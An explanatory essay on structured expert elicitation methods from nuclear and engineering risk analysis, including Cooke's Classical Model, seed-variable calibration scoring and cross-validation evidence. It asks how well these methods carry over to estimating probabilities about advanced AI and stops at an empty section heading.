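# Whether Expert Elicitation Methods from Engineering Risk Work for Unprecedented AI Questions

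## What is expert elicitation, and what is it being asked about AI?

Expert elicitation, also called structured expert judgment, is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' judgments of uncertain quantities as probabilities. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody can measure in time, such as the chance that a particular dam fails or the speed at which an invasive fish will spread through a lake. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued as guidance for a planned waste repository in Nevada, describes the usual division of labor. Subject-matter experts supply the judgments. A "normative" expert, trained in statistics and decision analysis, structures the sessions and teaches the others to express their beliefs as probabilities. A generalist who knows how the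 results will be used keeps the questions relevant. The guidance also warns against using elicitation to avoid collecting data, because judgment combines existing evidence but creates no new knowledge.

Researchers and regulators now want such numbers for advanced AI. The available methods come largely from nuclear engineering, where the original problem was also to assess an event with no historical record.

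### Why reactor safety needed experts

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, wanted to convince the public that serious reactor accidents were very unlikely. It had no accident statistics because the kind of meltdown in question was, as the NRC later put it, "an accident that had never happened before." According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed calculating the chance of the accident from the chances that individual components would fail, in a machine with thousands of safety components.

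The calculation uses two kinds of diagram. The first, a fault tree, starts from an unwanted event and works backward to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts, and the reactor loses cooling only if both fail. The tree joins the pumps with an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies 0.001 by 0.001 to get one in a million. If losing either pump is enough, the tree uses an OR gate instead, and the chance is about two in 1,000. The multiplication is valid only when the failures are independent, and a flood that disables both pumps would make one in a million far too low.

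An event tree runs the other way, starting from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and branching at each safety system that may work or fail. In an invented example, a pipe bursts once in 10,000 years of operation, the cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in 10. Multiplying these figures gives one release of radioactivity in 10 million years. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Rasmussen directed with Saul Levine of the AEC, was the first large-scale application of both diagrams, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). That paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts.

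The team still had to put numbers in the trees, and the records were poor. The NRC's *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes how the team gathered failure rates from the armed forces, NASA, general industry and nuclear plants, and counted 303 relevant failures at 17 reactors during 1972. These sources agreed only to within a factor of 10 to 100. The team therefore gave each failure rate a range that it believed had a 90% chance of containing the true value, and people with experience in reliability work and plant operation decided how much weight to give each data point. Because the team published the ranges alongside the raw values, outsiders could see how much the sources disagreed and how much of the result depended on judgment.

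The executive summary was less candid, presenting very low accident probabilities with more confidence than the limited data supported. Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the NRC set up an outside review in 1977. The NRC then disavowed the summary, according to its short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The study's reputation recovered only after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

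The NRC's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five American plants and appeared in final form in 1990. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories and partner institutions, describes the elicitation process as a response to criticism of the 1975 study, and credits it with making possible a comprehensive uncertainty analysis that the earlier work had lacked. The study used expert judgment where there was not enough operating data. The conference paper *Expert opinion in risk analysis* explains that some of the physical events were so rare or so violent that nobody could settle the questions about them at the time. For instance, the NRC asked one panel to judge whether heat would rupture the steam generator tubes before the molten core broke through the reactor vessel, and how much hydrogen would form inside the vessel. Hora and Iman (1989), in a journal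 article also titled *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, list the method's principles, including choosing experts for diversity of opinion, training them against known biases and documenting the findings completely.

Two formal elicitations of the same risk can produce different results. Kotra and colleagues describe two elicitations from the 1980s on earthquake hazard at reactors in the eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites, and the power industry's research institute covered 56 of those. Both teams used essentially the same data, but their results differed significantly. A later review attributed the difference mainly to how each team had combined its experts' answers.

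### The basic terms

A quantile is a value that the unknown quantity has a stated probability of not exceeding. In the 1975 study, for example, the 5% quantile for the chance that an emergency diesel generator fails to start was 1 in 100, and the 95% quantile was 1 in 10. The team assumed a log-normal distribution, which is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the median (the 50% quantile) is the geometric mean of those two values, √(0.01 × 0.1), or about 3 in 100. In most modern elicitations, the experts state all three quantiles themselves.

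Experts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For ranges, this means that an expert's 25% intervals should contain the true value 25% of the time (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*). Likewise, if an expert gives 90% intervals for 20 quantities, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 10 do, the expert is badly overconfident.

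Target variables are the unknown quantities that the analyst wants the experts to judge. Seed variables come from the same field, but the analyst knows their true values, or soon will, and the experts do not. Analysts use them to evaluate the experts' assessments objectively, according to TU Delft's course page *Questions of interest and calibration questions*. In a reactor study, the rupture of steam generator tubes during a meltdown could be a target. A seed could be the number of times diesel generators at a certain utility failed to start last year, if the analyst has the unpublished log.

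Uncertainty can come from randomness or from ignorance. An engineer who knows that a generator fails three times in 100 starts still cannot predict whether it will start tonight, and more study will not help. If she does not know the failure rate, a thousand test starts would remove most of that ignorance. Real estimates often mix the two, as the 1975 ranges did by covering both variation from plant to plant and the imprecision of the records.

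### How groups of experts arrive at a number

Delphi is the oldest of the well-known group methods. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described it in 1963. The experts answer a questionnaire separately and usually anonymously. The organizer sends back a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with reasons, and the experts may revise theirs. Rounds continue until the answers converge or stop changing. The experts don't have to meet, which keeps a senior or talkative member from dominating.

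In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator leads a group of experts. They train on a practice problem, then declare their interests, their expertise and the evidence they rely on. Each expert privately gives a minimum and maximum, a median and the quartiles, in an order meant to reduce anchoring and overconfidence. The facilitator fits a curve to each set of answers and shows the curves to the group, which discusses the differences and works toward one distribution. Williams and colleagues explain that honest agreement may be impossible, so the experts judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The facilitator then tells them what their curve implies, and they adjust it if an implication looks wrong.

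The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) borrows from both. Experts first research the question and give private estimates with reasons. They then see one another's answers and argue about the evidence, looking for ways the first estimates could be wrong. They don't have to agree, and each gives a second private estimate. The analyst averages these second estimates with equal or unequal weights. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that in several IDEA data sets experts stayed close to their first answers and changed them only when they heard a good reason to.

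No one knows which of these works best. Hanea and colleagues found no adequately powered experiment that compares the established protocols. Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with two forms of mathematical averaging in an elicitation for a clinical trial on motor neurone disease, and SHELF performed better. But the study had only three experts, too few to support a firm conclusion.

### Procedure and scoring

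The toolkit has two separable parts, procedure and scoring. The procedure consists of clear questions, training, independent first estimates, discussion and written reasons. In scoring, the analyst tests the experts on seed variables and may give more weight to those who do well, as in Roger Cooke's Classical Model, the best-tested method of this type. SHELF can run without seed variables, and so can IDEA with equal weights. The Classical Model requires them, and its experts don't debate one another's estimates.

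The two parts make different demands on the subject matter. An analyst can insist on private first estimates and written reasons whatever the subject, as long as the question is precise enough that some observation would, at least in principle, answer it. The case for this part is partly common sense, since private estimates guard against groupthink and written reasons sometimes reveal that two experts have read the same question differently. Experiments also suggest that discussion usually improves a group's judgment. The evidence for much of the rest is thin. Hanea and colleagues say that the advice on training grew out of good practice rather than formal studies, and that nobody has rigorously measured what facilitators contribute.

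To score experts, the analyst must also find seed questions, which have known answers and resemble the target question, and then assume that experts who are accurate on the seed questions will be accurate on the target. Hanea and colleagues call this the main assumption behind measuring past performance, and they concede that researchers know little about what makes a good seed question. They still defend the practice because credentials and peer recommendations do not predict who judges uncertain facts well, so without seed questions analysts have almost no way to check a study's output. The elicitation procedure may well carry over to questions about AI while the scoring works for only some of them, or for none.

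### Three kinds of question about AI

Part of the demand for AI probabilities comes from regulation. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not define them. Other sources of numbers have gaps. Benchmark tests indicate whether an AI system has a capability but give little evidence of how likely anyone is to use it for harm. Incidents are reported selectively, and the reports rarely record what the AI contributed. Expert judgment is the obvious way to fill these gaps, though Jackson and colleagues add that experts also struggle when they have no prior data. Fault tree diagrams have a limitation too, because they suit machines whose ways of failing engineers can list in advance, and nobody can yet do that for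 a general-purpose AI system deployed in the world.

How serious these difficulties are depends on what the experts have to judge. A short-run question is one that will have an answer within months or a few years. An example is how many incidents from 2027 the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a public database, will list on July 1, 2028. Experts can give quantiles for that number, and an analyst can score them against the listed count on that date. The setting is new, but this is otherwise an ordinary forecasting question, and once answered it could serve as a seed question.

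A risk-model parameter is one number inside a larger model, like the pump's failure rate in a fault tree. An analyst studying cybercrime might ask for the probability that a small criminal gang, helped by an AI system that can solve a particular benchmark task, gains initial access to a mid-sized company's network. Gangs attempt such break-ins often enough that the probability can be interpreted as a frequency, although no one has a record of all the attempts and the benchmark condition makes matching cases hard to find.

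An unprecedented-outcome question concerns the probability of an event with no past cases, such as AI causing the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity before 2100. If the catastrophe does not happen, nobody can score the answers until 2100. Even then, the result would barely separate an expert who said 1% from one who said 10%, because they would have given the actual outcome probabilities of 99% and 90%.

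Uncertainty about such an answer is also harder to interpret. When experts estimate a frequency, such as the gang's success rate, they can put a range around their best estimate and treat its ends as quantiles. Hanea and colleagues note that this doesn't work for a one-off event, because there is no underlying rate for the range to contain. They would still ask for upper and lower bounds, to make the experts think harder about how they could be wrong, but would use only the best estimate in the analysis. Users of the Classical Model advise against asking for such bounds. Hanea and colleagues consider it a sensible intuition that asking for bounds improves the best estimate, but say researchers have not tested it enough.

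## How do seed variables test experts, and does the test predict anything?

Roger Cooke developed the Classical Model at Delft University of Technology. Its name comes from classical hypothesis testing. The analyst uses the seed variables to test the hypothesis that the true values fall between each expert's quantiles as often as that expert says they will. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) gives the formulas and the results of 45 expert panels.

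### From three quantiles to a calibration score

For each seed variable, the expert states her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5% quantile, between the 5% and 50% quantiles, between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and above the 95% quantile. If she is calibrated, true values land in these bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst counts how many of the N seeds' true values fell in each bin and divides by N to get the observed shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄).

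The distance between the observed shares and the promised ones is a quantity called relative information:

I(s;p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum, which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. If the expert is calibrated and the seeds are independent, then for large N the statistic 2N·I(s;p) follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the standard distribution for comparing counts in four categories with their expected values. The calibration score is the p-value, the chance that a calibrated expert would produce a statistic at least this large. A score near zero means the expert's stated probabilities are hard to believe.

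Here are four invented experts with ten seeds each.

| Expert | True values in the four bins | I(s;p) | 2N·I(s;p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.751 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.105 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| D | 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0.799 | 15.97 | 0.001 |

For A, the sum is 0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. A calibrated expert would do at least that badly 83% of the time. Nobody can score higher than A on ten seeds, because a perfect score of 1 would require half a true value in each outer bin. Hanea and Nane (2021) note in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* that a perfect score requires at least 20 seeds.

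B is overconfident, because six of the ten true values fell outside her 90% ranges. C's ranges contained all ten, but C's score is slightly reduced for being too cautious. D's ranges also contained all ten, but every one of his medians was too high, and he scores even worse than B. A real panel on how fast radioactive particles settle out of the air gave medians that were too low. When the analysts averaged the experts' estimates with equal weights, 13 of the 14 true values lay above the combined median, and the calibration score was 0.001.

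Ten seeds make for a rough test. Hanea and Nane simulated the statistic for a calibrated expert and found that its distribution is still far from the chi-square curve with ten seeds, although the two agree with 100. In another of their examples, an expert has the same results as A, except that four of her medians are moved to match the true values exactly. Her ranges are the same and her best estimates are better, but her score drops from 0.83 to 0.39 because a value equal to the median counts as falling below it, so her bins now hold 1, 6, 2 and 1 true values. Hanea and Nane conclude that analysts should not read much into differences between good scores. However, the weighting formula uses the scores directly, so if the two experts were equally informative, the first would get about two-thirds of the weight and the second one-third.

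### Information, weights and the combined distribution

An expert can be calibrated and still know very little. A forecaster who gives the long-run distribution of rainfall every morning will be calibrated, but her forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The second score therefore measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are.

For each seed, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, usually extends it by 10% at both ends, and spreads probability evenly over it as a background. When the answers span about four orders of magnitude or more, the analyst does this on a logarithmic scale. An expert's information score for the seed is the sum of pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ) over her four bins, where rₖ is the share of the range that lies in bin k. Her overall information score is the average over all the seeds.

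Suppose a question asks for a percentage, with a background range of 0 to 100. An expert whose 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 earns an information score of 0.55. Percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 earn about 1.15, which fits the rule of thumb in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a supplement to a journal article on the method, that halving the 90% range roughly doubles the score. The score also depends on how the expert spreads probability within that range. Hanea and Nane point out that percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also earn about 1.15, because the expert has put 45% of her probability between 15 and 17. An expert can get a high information score by giving very narrow ranges, whether or not they contain the true value, so the score is useful only in combination with calibration.

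The weight is the product of the two scores, with a cut-off α:

weight = calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least α; otherwise 0

The product depends mostly on calibration, as Cooke intended. If B is twice as informative as A, her share of the weight before any cut-off is (2 × 0.0018) / (0.828 + 2 × 0.0018), or 0.43%. She would need to be about 460 times as informative as A to match A's weight. Hanea and Nane report information scores from 0.25 to 3.81 for 322 experts in the older Delft studies, so the highest score is only about 15 times the lowest.

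The analyst chooses the cut-off α by trial. For each candidate, the analyst computes the weighted combination of the experts, scores it on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. Any cut-off above 0.0018 removes B. Often most of the panel gets zero weight, and in 15 of the 45 Delft panels a single expert received all the weight. When clients object, as they sometimes do, Cooke and Goossens answer that experts with zero weight still have value, because the other experts have already supplied what they know, and because a large panel shows how much the result changes when an expert is removed. The first reason holds for a good expert who overlaps with a better one, but it is less convincing for someone like B, who gets no weight because her ranges kept missing the true values.

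In the last step, the analyst averages the experts' distributions. She spreads each expert's probability evenly within that expert's bins, and the combined probability of any interval is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities for it. Averaging the quantiles instead is easier but can give quite a different result. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, imagine one expert with a 90% range from 0 to 1 and another with a range from 10 to 11. Averaging their quantiles gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either original and lies where neither expert expects the answer to be. Averaging their distributions keeps both possibilities and gives a range from about 0 to 11.

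Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, explain the effect mathematically. Averaging quantiles is equivalent to taking the harmonic mean of the experts' probability densities at matching quantiles, and a harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99, for example, is about 0.02. Any expert who considers a region unlikely can therefore nearly remove it from the group's answer. Lichtendahl and colleagues argued for averaging quantiles in 2013, but when Bamber and colleagues tried it on 33 expert panels, the results failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 panels and at the 0.1% level in nine. Averaging quantiles does produce narrow ranges, and it ranked first on the combined score in four of the 33 panels, but an analyst who wants the ranges to contain the truth should avoid it.

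### The record on the seeds themselves

The 2008 Delft database covered 521 experts and about 67,000 individual judgments, on subjects that included reactor accidents, volcanoes, option trading and falls from ladders. For each of the 45 panels, Cooke and Goossens compared the performance-weighted combination, the equal-weighted combination and the best single expert. Performance weighting had the highest combined score in 27 panels. In another 15, it gave all the weight to the best expert, so the two were identical. The best expert scored highest in two of the remaining three panels, and equal weighting scored highest in one.

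Equal weighting did better than that tally suggests. Although it was more informative than the best expert in only two of the 45 panels, its calibration score was higher in 25. This is probably because most experts are overconfident and disagree with one another, so an average of their distributions is wide enough to include many values that each of them misses. In 49 studies completed after 2006, only 140 of 530 experts passed the calibration test at the 5% level, according to the same journal supplement.

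Individual experts did worse than usual in a study that the World Health Organization (WHO) ran in 2013 and 2014. The WHO asked 72 experts around the world what share of various diseases comes from food. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, report that only four of the 72 passed at the 5% level. Equal weighting brought the panels up to acceptable calibration, but the average information score fell from 1.56 for individuals to about 0.5. Performance weighting recovered much of the loss, averaging 1.14, and only one of 112 distinct panels then failed the test at the 5% level. (The panels overlapped heavily, so these are not 112 separate experiments.)

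Performance weighting had the higher combined score in 69% of the WHO panels, compared with 97% of 33 other studies. Aspinall and colleagues attribute the gap to the compromises that a worldwide study required. None of the experts had done this kind of elicitation before, and they answered remotely, in five languages, without the usual face-to-face interviews. If they are right, the benefit of scoring depends partly on procedure, because panels with little practice in stating quantiles contain fewer good performers for the analyst to identify.

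Neither score rewards an expert for a median close to the truth, but analysts often report the median as the best estimate. Cooke and colleagues therefore measured how far medians fell from the truth in the 49 later studies. The median of the performance-weighted distribution was "58%" closer than their baseline, the plain average of the experts' medians. This is a ratio of 1.58 between the two errors, so the error was about 37% smaller. Much of that gain came from averaging distributions instead of medians, which beat the baseline by a ratio of 1.29 even with equal weights. Dividing 1.58 by 1.29 shows that performance weighting gave errors about 18% smaller than equal weighting of the same distributions. Cooke and colleagues describe no held-out seeds for this comparison, so even the 18% may overstate the benefit of performance weighting.

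### What happens on seeds that did not set the weights

All the results so far come from scoring a combination on the same seeds that determined its weights. In 2008, Robert Clemen raised a serious concern about the method's out-of-sample performance. The analyst picks the experts' weights, and even the cut-off, because they do well on a particular set of ten or so questions, so they are bound to look good on those questions. Equal weighting has no such advantage because it doesn't use the seeds. Cooke and Goossens acknowledged that forecasting techniques always do better on the data used to set them up than on new data.

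Cross-validation is the main reply. The analyst sets the weights on some of the seeds, the training set, and scores the result on the others, the test set. In 2014 Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani did this for 62 studies, using every possible split into training and test sets. Bamber and colleagues summarize the outcome as clearly favorable to performance weighting. In 2017 Colson and Cooke ran the same code on 33 studies completed after 2006, with 320 experts. They settled on a training set of 80% of the seeds, because too small a set gives erratic weights that don't resemble those of the full study, and too large a set leaves almost no seeds to test on.

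Cooke and colleagues extended the exercise to 49 studies. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight for training and leave two for testing. They averaged each weighting's combined scores over all 45 test sets, and performance weighting scored higher in 42 of the 49 studies. If each study were an independent coin toss, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about two in ten million. The studies are not fully independent, since six concern grants to enroll children in health insurance and four concern antibiotic resistance in different European countries, but chance is still a poor explanation for the result.

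The typical ratio of performance weighting's combined score to equal weighting's was 1.63, but this lead came entirely from information. On the test seeds, performance weighting had an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. On the seeds that set the weights, by contrast, Hanea and Nane found performance weighting clearly better calibrated in 51% of 63 studies and equal weighting in only 8%. Out of sample, then, performance weighting gives narrower ranges but modestly worse calibration. That is acceptable for many engineering decisions, but an analyst who mainly wants a range that will not miss a disaster might reasonably prefer equal weighting.

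How much the weights help depends on how well calibrated the panel's best expert is. The typical ratio was 2.1 when that expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was below. The numbers of experts and seed variables mattered less.

Cross-validation also shows that the weights can be unstable. One of the 49 studies, on ice sheets, had 20 experts and 16 seeds, which gives 560 possible training sets of 13 seeds. Eight experts received some weight on at least one of these sets. For seven of them, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which three seeds were left out. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but cannot confirm the weights from any one study. A client who commissions a single elicitation gets one set of weights, which might have favored different experts if the seeds had been slightly different.

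In *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (2016), Cooke also disputes the arithmetic of earlier cross-validations. He argues that the figures Lin and Cheng published in 2008 often fail to match the original studies, that six of their 28 cases can't be identified with confidence, and that Flandoli and colleagues, in 2011, used code that optimized the weights incorrectly. But his corrections don't all favor performance weighting. For a study of the volcano Vesuvius, with eight seeds for training and eight for testing, Flandoli and colleagues reported similar scores of 0.377 for performance weighting and 0.365 for equal weighting. The corrected code gives 0.231 and 0.380, which clearly favors equal weighting. One case doesn't overturn the usual result, found in 42 out of 49 cases, but it shows that the result can fail even in a study with ample seed variables.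 Cooke and his collaborators also wrote most of the validation work, although they have made the data public so that others can check it.

### Are some experts really better, or just luckier?

Cross-validation tests a combination of experts on very few questions. With two test seeds and four bins, only ten different outcomes are possible, so the calibration scores are crude. Cooke and colleagues therefore examined more directly whether experts differ in ways that last from one seed to the next, or whether a high score is just luck. They call the second possibility the random expert hypothesis.

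To test whether experts differ only by luck, the researchers scrambled the panels. For a panel of 15 experts and ten seeds, a computer randomly assigns the 15 real answers to the first seed to 15 artificial experts, one each, then repeats this for every other seed. Each artificial expert ends up with a mixture of answers from different people. If the real experts differ only by luck, scores should vary about as much in the scrambled panels as in the real one. If some experts are consistently better than others, scores should vary more in the real panel, because scrambling mixes the better experts' answers with everyone else's.

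The team scrambled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. One measure was the panel's average calibration score. Chance alone would put about two or three real panels above the 95th percentile of their scrambled versions, but 20 scored that high. The real panel beat the median of its scrambled versions in 42 of the 49 studies (by coincidence, the same count as in the cross-validation). A test using the exact percentiles puts the probability of such results under the random expert hypothesis at about three in a trillion.

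This is strong evidence that experts differ in how well they judge uncertainty and that the difference persists across a study's seeds, but it is weaker evidence about any single panel. In 29 of the 49 studies, the real panel did not reach the 95th percentile on this measure, so an analyst looking at only one of these studies could not rule out luck with the usual confidence. Panels with more seeds tended to stand out more, which supports Hanea and Nane's advice to use at least 15 seeds in a workshop of a day or longer, rather than the eight to ten Cooke originally recommended.

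Cooke and colleagues go further and argue that equal weighting presupposes the random expert hypothesis, so rejecting the hypothesis means rejecting equal weighting. That does not follow, because an analyst can believe that some experts are better and still weight them equally. Ten questions are too few to tell which experts are better, as the swings in the ice-sheet weights suggest. The cross-validation results are the evidence on a separate question, whether estimated weights are accurate enough to be worth using.

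### Does the score reward honest answers?

An expert who knows how the analyst will score her might distort her answers to gain influence. Analysts try to prevent this with *proper* scoring rules, under which an expert expects the best score by stating what she really believes. Some natural-looking rules lack this property. For example, if an analyst pays a forecaster in proportion to the probability she gave to whatever happened, a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% earns the most on average by saying 100%.

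Concern about gaming is also why analysts who use the Classical Model don't simply choose the weights that give the best combined result. In a Delft study of Dutch property rents, doing so would have given one portfolio manager no weight and another a positive weight, although the first was better calibrated (with a score of 0.15 against 0.02). Cooke and Goossens argue that such weights would seem haphazard to the experts and tempt them to distort their answers.

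Cooke's supplement contains a proof, sketched here, that the weight formula is proper in the long run. Suppose an expert believes that true values will fall into her four bins with probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, independently for each seed. As the number of seeds grows, she expects the observed shares to settle on those figures, and her expected score stays above zero. If she instead states quantiles that she believes have other probabilities, she expects the shares to settle elsewhere. The statistic 2N·I(s;p) then grows without limit, and her score eventually falls below the cut-off. The information score can't make up for this, provided it stays between fixed positive limits.

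The dispute is about what this guarantees in practice, with ten seeds rather than an unlimited number. With ten, an expert can gain slightly by misstating her beliefs. If she cares only about calibration and widens her 90% ranges until she privately gives them a 93% chance of containing the truth, her expected calibration score rises from about 0.44 to about 0.45. Wider ranges lower her information score, however, so the full weight can even reward ranges slightly narrower than her honest ones. Few experts could exploit an advantage of that size, or would bother to.

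Two other gaps seem more important. First, the proof treats the cut-off as fixed, but in practice the analyst chooses it after seeing everyone's answers, so an expert's weight depends partly on how the rest of the panel did. Second, the score can reward honesty only on the seed questions. Hanea and Nane note that experts will recognize some of these as seeds, particularly those about past events. An expert with a stake in the outcome could answer the seeds carefully, earn a high weight and then slant her answers to the target questions without lowering her score.

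### From seeds to targets

Cross-validation and scrambling both test how experts perform on seeds. An expert who did well on eight seeds will probably do better than her colleagues on the other two, which come from the same study and were usually written by the same analyst in the same format. The client wants to know about the targets, and has to assume that accuracy on seeds carries over to them (the transfer assumption). Researchers can rarely test this, because most targets stay unobserved. Even the study of whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, with 10 experts and 15 seeds, contributes only its seed results to the record of 49 studies.

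Cooke and Goossens do not claim to have settled whether differences between experts persist beyond the seeds. They say that if they did not, it would "cast a long shadow" over performance weighting. They leave it to the client to judge whether performance on the seeds is relevant to the targets. They advise analysts who can't find suitable seeds to abandon performance-based weights and pursue another goal, such as fairly representing the views of the expert community.

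The little evidence available suggests that experts' accuracy may not carry over to very different questions or tasks. Cooke and Goossens cite 1988 research in which experts' performance on almanac-style general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance in their own field. Hanea and Nane cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. Hanea and Nane therefore want seeds to have exactly the same format as the targets. They rank predictions within the subject itself as the most desirable seeds, and past values in a neighboring subject as a last resort.

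The Delft studies vary widely on this scale. In a study of Dutch flood defenses, the seeds were ratios of predicted to measured water levels about 2 meters above a baseline, and the targets were the same ratios above 3.5 meters. The experts had to extrapolate, but only along one familiar dimension. In a study of space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked particles that entered orbit each year from 1961 to 1986, and the targets described the flow of debris over the following ten years. The experts did not know the yearly numbers and assumed they grew steadily, but they actually varied almost at random. Cooke and Goossens call this choice of seeds unsuccessful because the questions were on the right topic but did not draw on what the experts knew.

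In one study, the seed and target questions were the same, so performance on one did not have to carry over to the other. Traders estimated the next morning's opening level of the Amsterdam stock index. They judged their own uncertainty well, and their combined forecasts had an excellent calibration score of 0.95 with either kind of weighting. But those forecasts predicted the opening level no better than a simple historical average.

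The Dutch rent study comes closest to testing transfer from seeds to targets. Three portfolio managers and two risk analysts gave quantiles for 16 seeds, which were office rent indices for large cities, and 15 targets, which were rents on properties that an investment firm managed. A year later the researchers collected the actual rents. Over all 31 variables, the performance-weighted combination, which was a single portfolio manager, had a calibration score of 0.82, while equal weighting scored 0.005. The equal-weighted medians were nonetheless slightly closer to the true values. Because the 31 variables include the 16 seeds, the scores do not isolate performance on the targets. The seeds and targets were also very similar, since all were Dutch property rents, and the answers were available after only a year.

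## What do engineering questions have that many AI questions lack?

Few questions about AI are as convenient as the ones about Dutch rents. Whether seed scores can guide an analyst on the rest depends on what the transfer assumption requires.

### The transfer assumption in exact terms

The share of true values that falls in each of an expert's four bins describes her pattern of error, and the analyst estimates these shares from the seed questions. The analyst is justified in using the estimates to weight the expert's answers to the target questions only if her errors on those questions follow the same pattern.

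Performance weighting can beat equal weighting as long as the experts keep roughly the same ranking from the seeds to the targets, but the analyst can promise calibrated results only if the errors themselves stay the same. Suppose expert A's 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time on the seeds but only 60% of the time on the targets, while expert B's contain it 60% and 30% of the time. A is still the better judge, so it makes sense to favor A. But if A gets all the weight, a range that the analyst presents as 90% certain will miss the truth 40% of the time.

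Bolger and Rowe disputed the assumption in 2015, and Rae and Alexander summarize the debate in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (2017). Bolger and Rowe argue that seed scores mostly measure skill at describing probabilities, so a well-calibrated person who knows little can outscore an overconfident specialist. They see no reason why that advantage should carry over to the targets. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, not accuracy, and he sees no reason why calibration should not carry over. Granger Morgan, an engineer who has written widely on expert elicitation, shares some of Bolger and Rowe's reservations in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple* (2015).

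In the 1988 research on almanac questions, people who did well on general knowledge did not do well in their own field. They should have if seed scores measured a general skill at stating probabilities, so the result counts against Bolger and Rowe's account of what seeds measure. It also counts against assuming that calibration carries over to any subject. Calibration plausibly depends on knowing the limits of one's knowledge of a particular subject.

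In *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke wrote that the most important issue Clemen had raised was performance beyond the seeds. He split the seeds of 13 studies in half, set the weights on each half and scored them on the other. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 20 of the 26 runs. Splitting the seeds in half imitates real use more closely than removing one at a time, because one set of weights is applied to a whole batch of new questions. Like the later cross-validations, though, it tested the experts only on seeds.

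### When errors are likely to keep the same pattern

Transfer makes sense only if the target is an observable and sharply defined quantity. Otherwise no true value ever falls in a bin, and the expert has no pattern of error on the targets. Cooke (2006), in *Expert Judgment*, advises analysts to ask experts only about possible measurements, and adds that not every problem is suitable for expert judgment. The peak pressure inside a containment building during a meltdown counts as a possible measurement because an instrument could record it, even though nobody plans to run the test.

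The experts also need relevant experience and feedback on it. Rae and Alexander argue that practice builds expertise only when people find out clearly and regularly how well they did. Engineers often don't get this feedback. The international standard for safety-critical electronic systems, IEC 61508, sets target failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate that a system meets them, even at the least demanding level. An engineer who approves such a system never learns whether her estimate was right. Rae and Alexander conclude that she is really endorsing the design and the process behind it, even if she expresses her judgment as a probability.

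The same mechanisms should also govern the seed questions and the target questions. In the Dutch flood study, an expert who misjudged how wind drives water up a channel would probably make a similar mistake at water levels of 2 and 3.5 meters. But if the river overflows a dike upstream once it reaches 3 meters, higher levels depend on different physics, and her record at 2 meters is a poor guide to her accuracy at 3.5.

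Analysts who break a risk into parts must also be able to list the ways the system can fail. If they leave an accident path out of the tree, no expert is asked to estimate it, and good scores on seed questions won't reveal the omission. Analysts can't yet list the failure modes of advanced AI, and Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk.

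Finally, the system should change slowly compared with the time it takes to collect seed questions and use the answers. A diesel generator's failures last year are relevant this year because it is still the same machine. If the operator replaces it with a different design every six months, an expert's track record on the old generators becomes less informative, even if it was excellent.

Not every engineering question meets all these conditions. The reactor panels judged physical events that nobody had observed, and some of the Delft seeds matched their targets poorly. But engineers can often find a related quantity that follows the same physics and has been measured.

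### Are there any experts?

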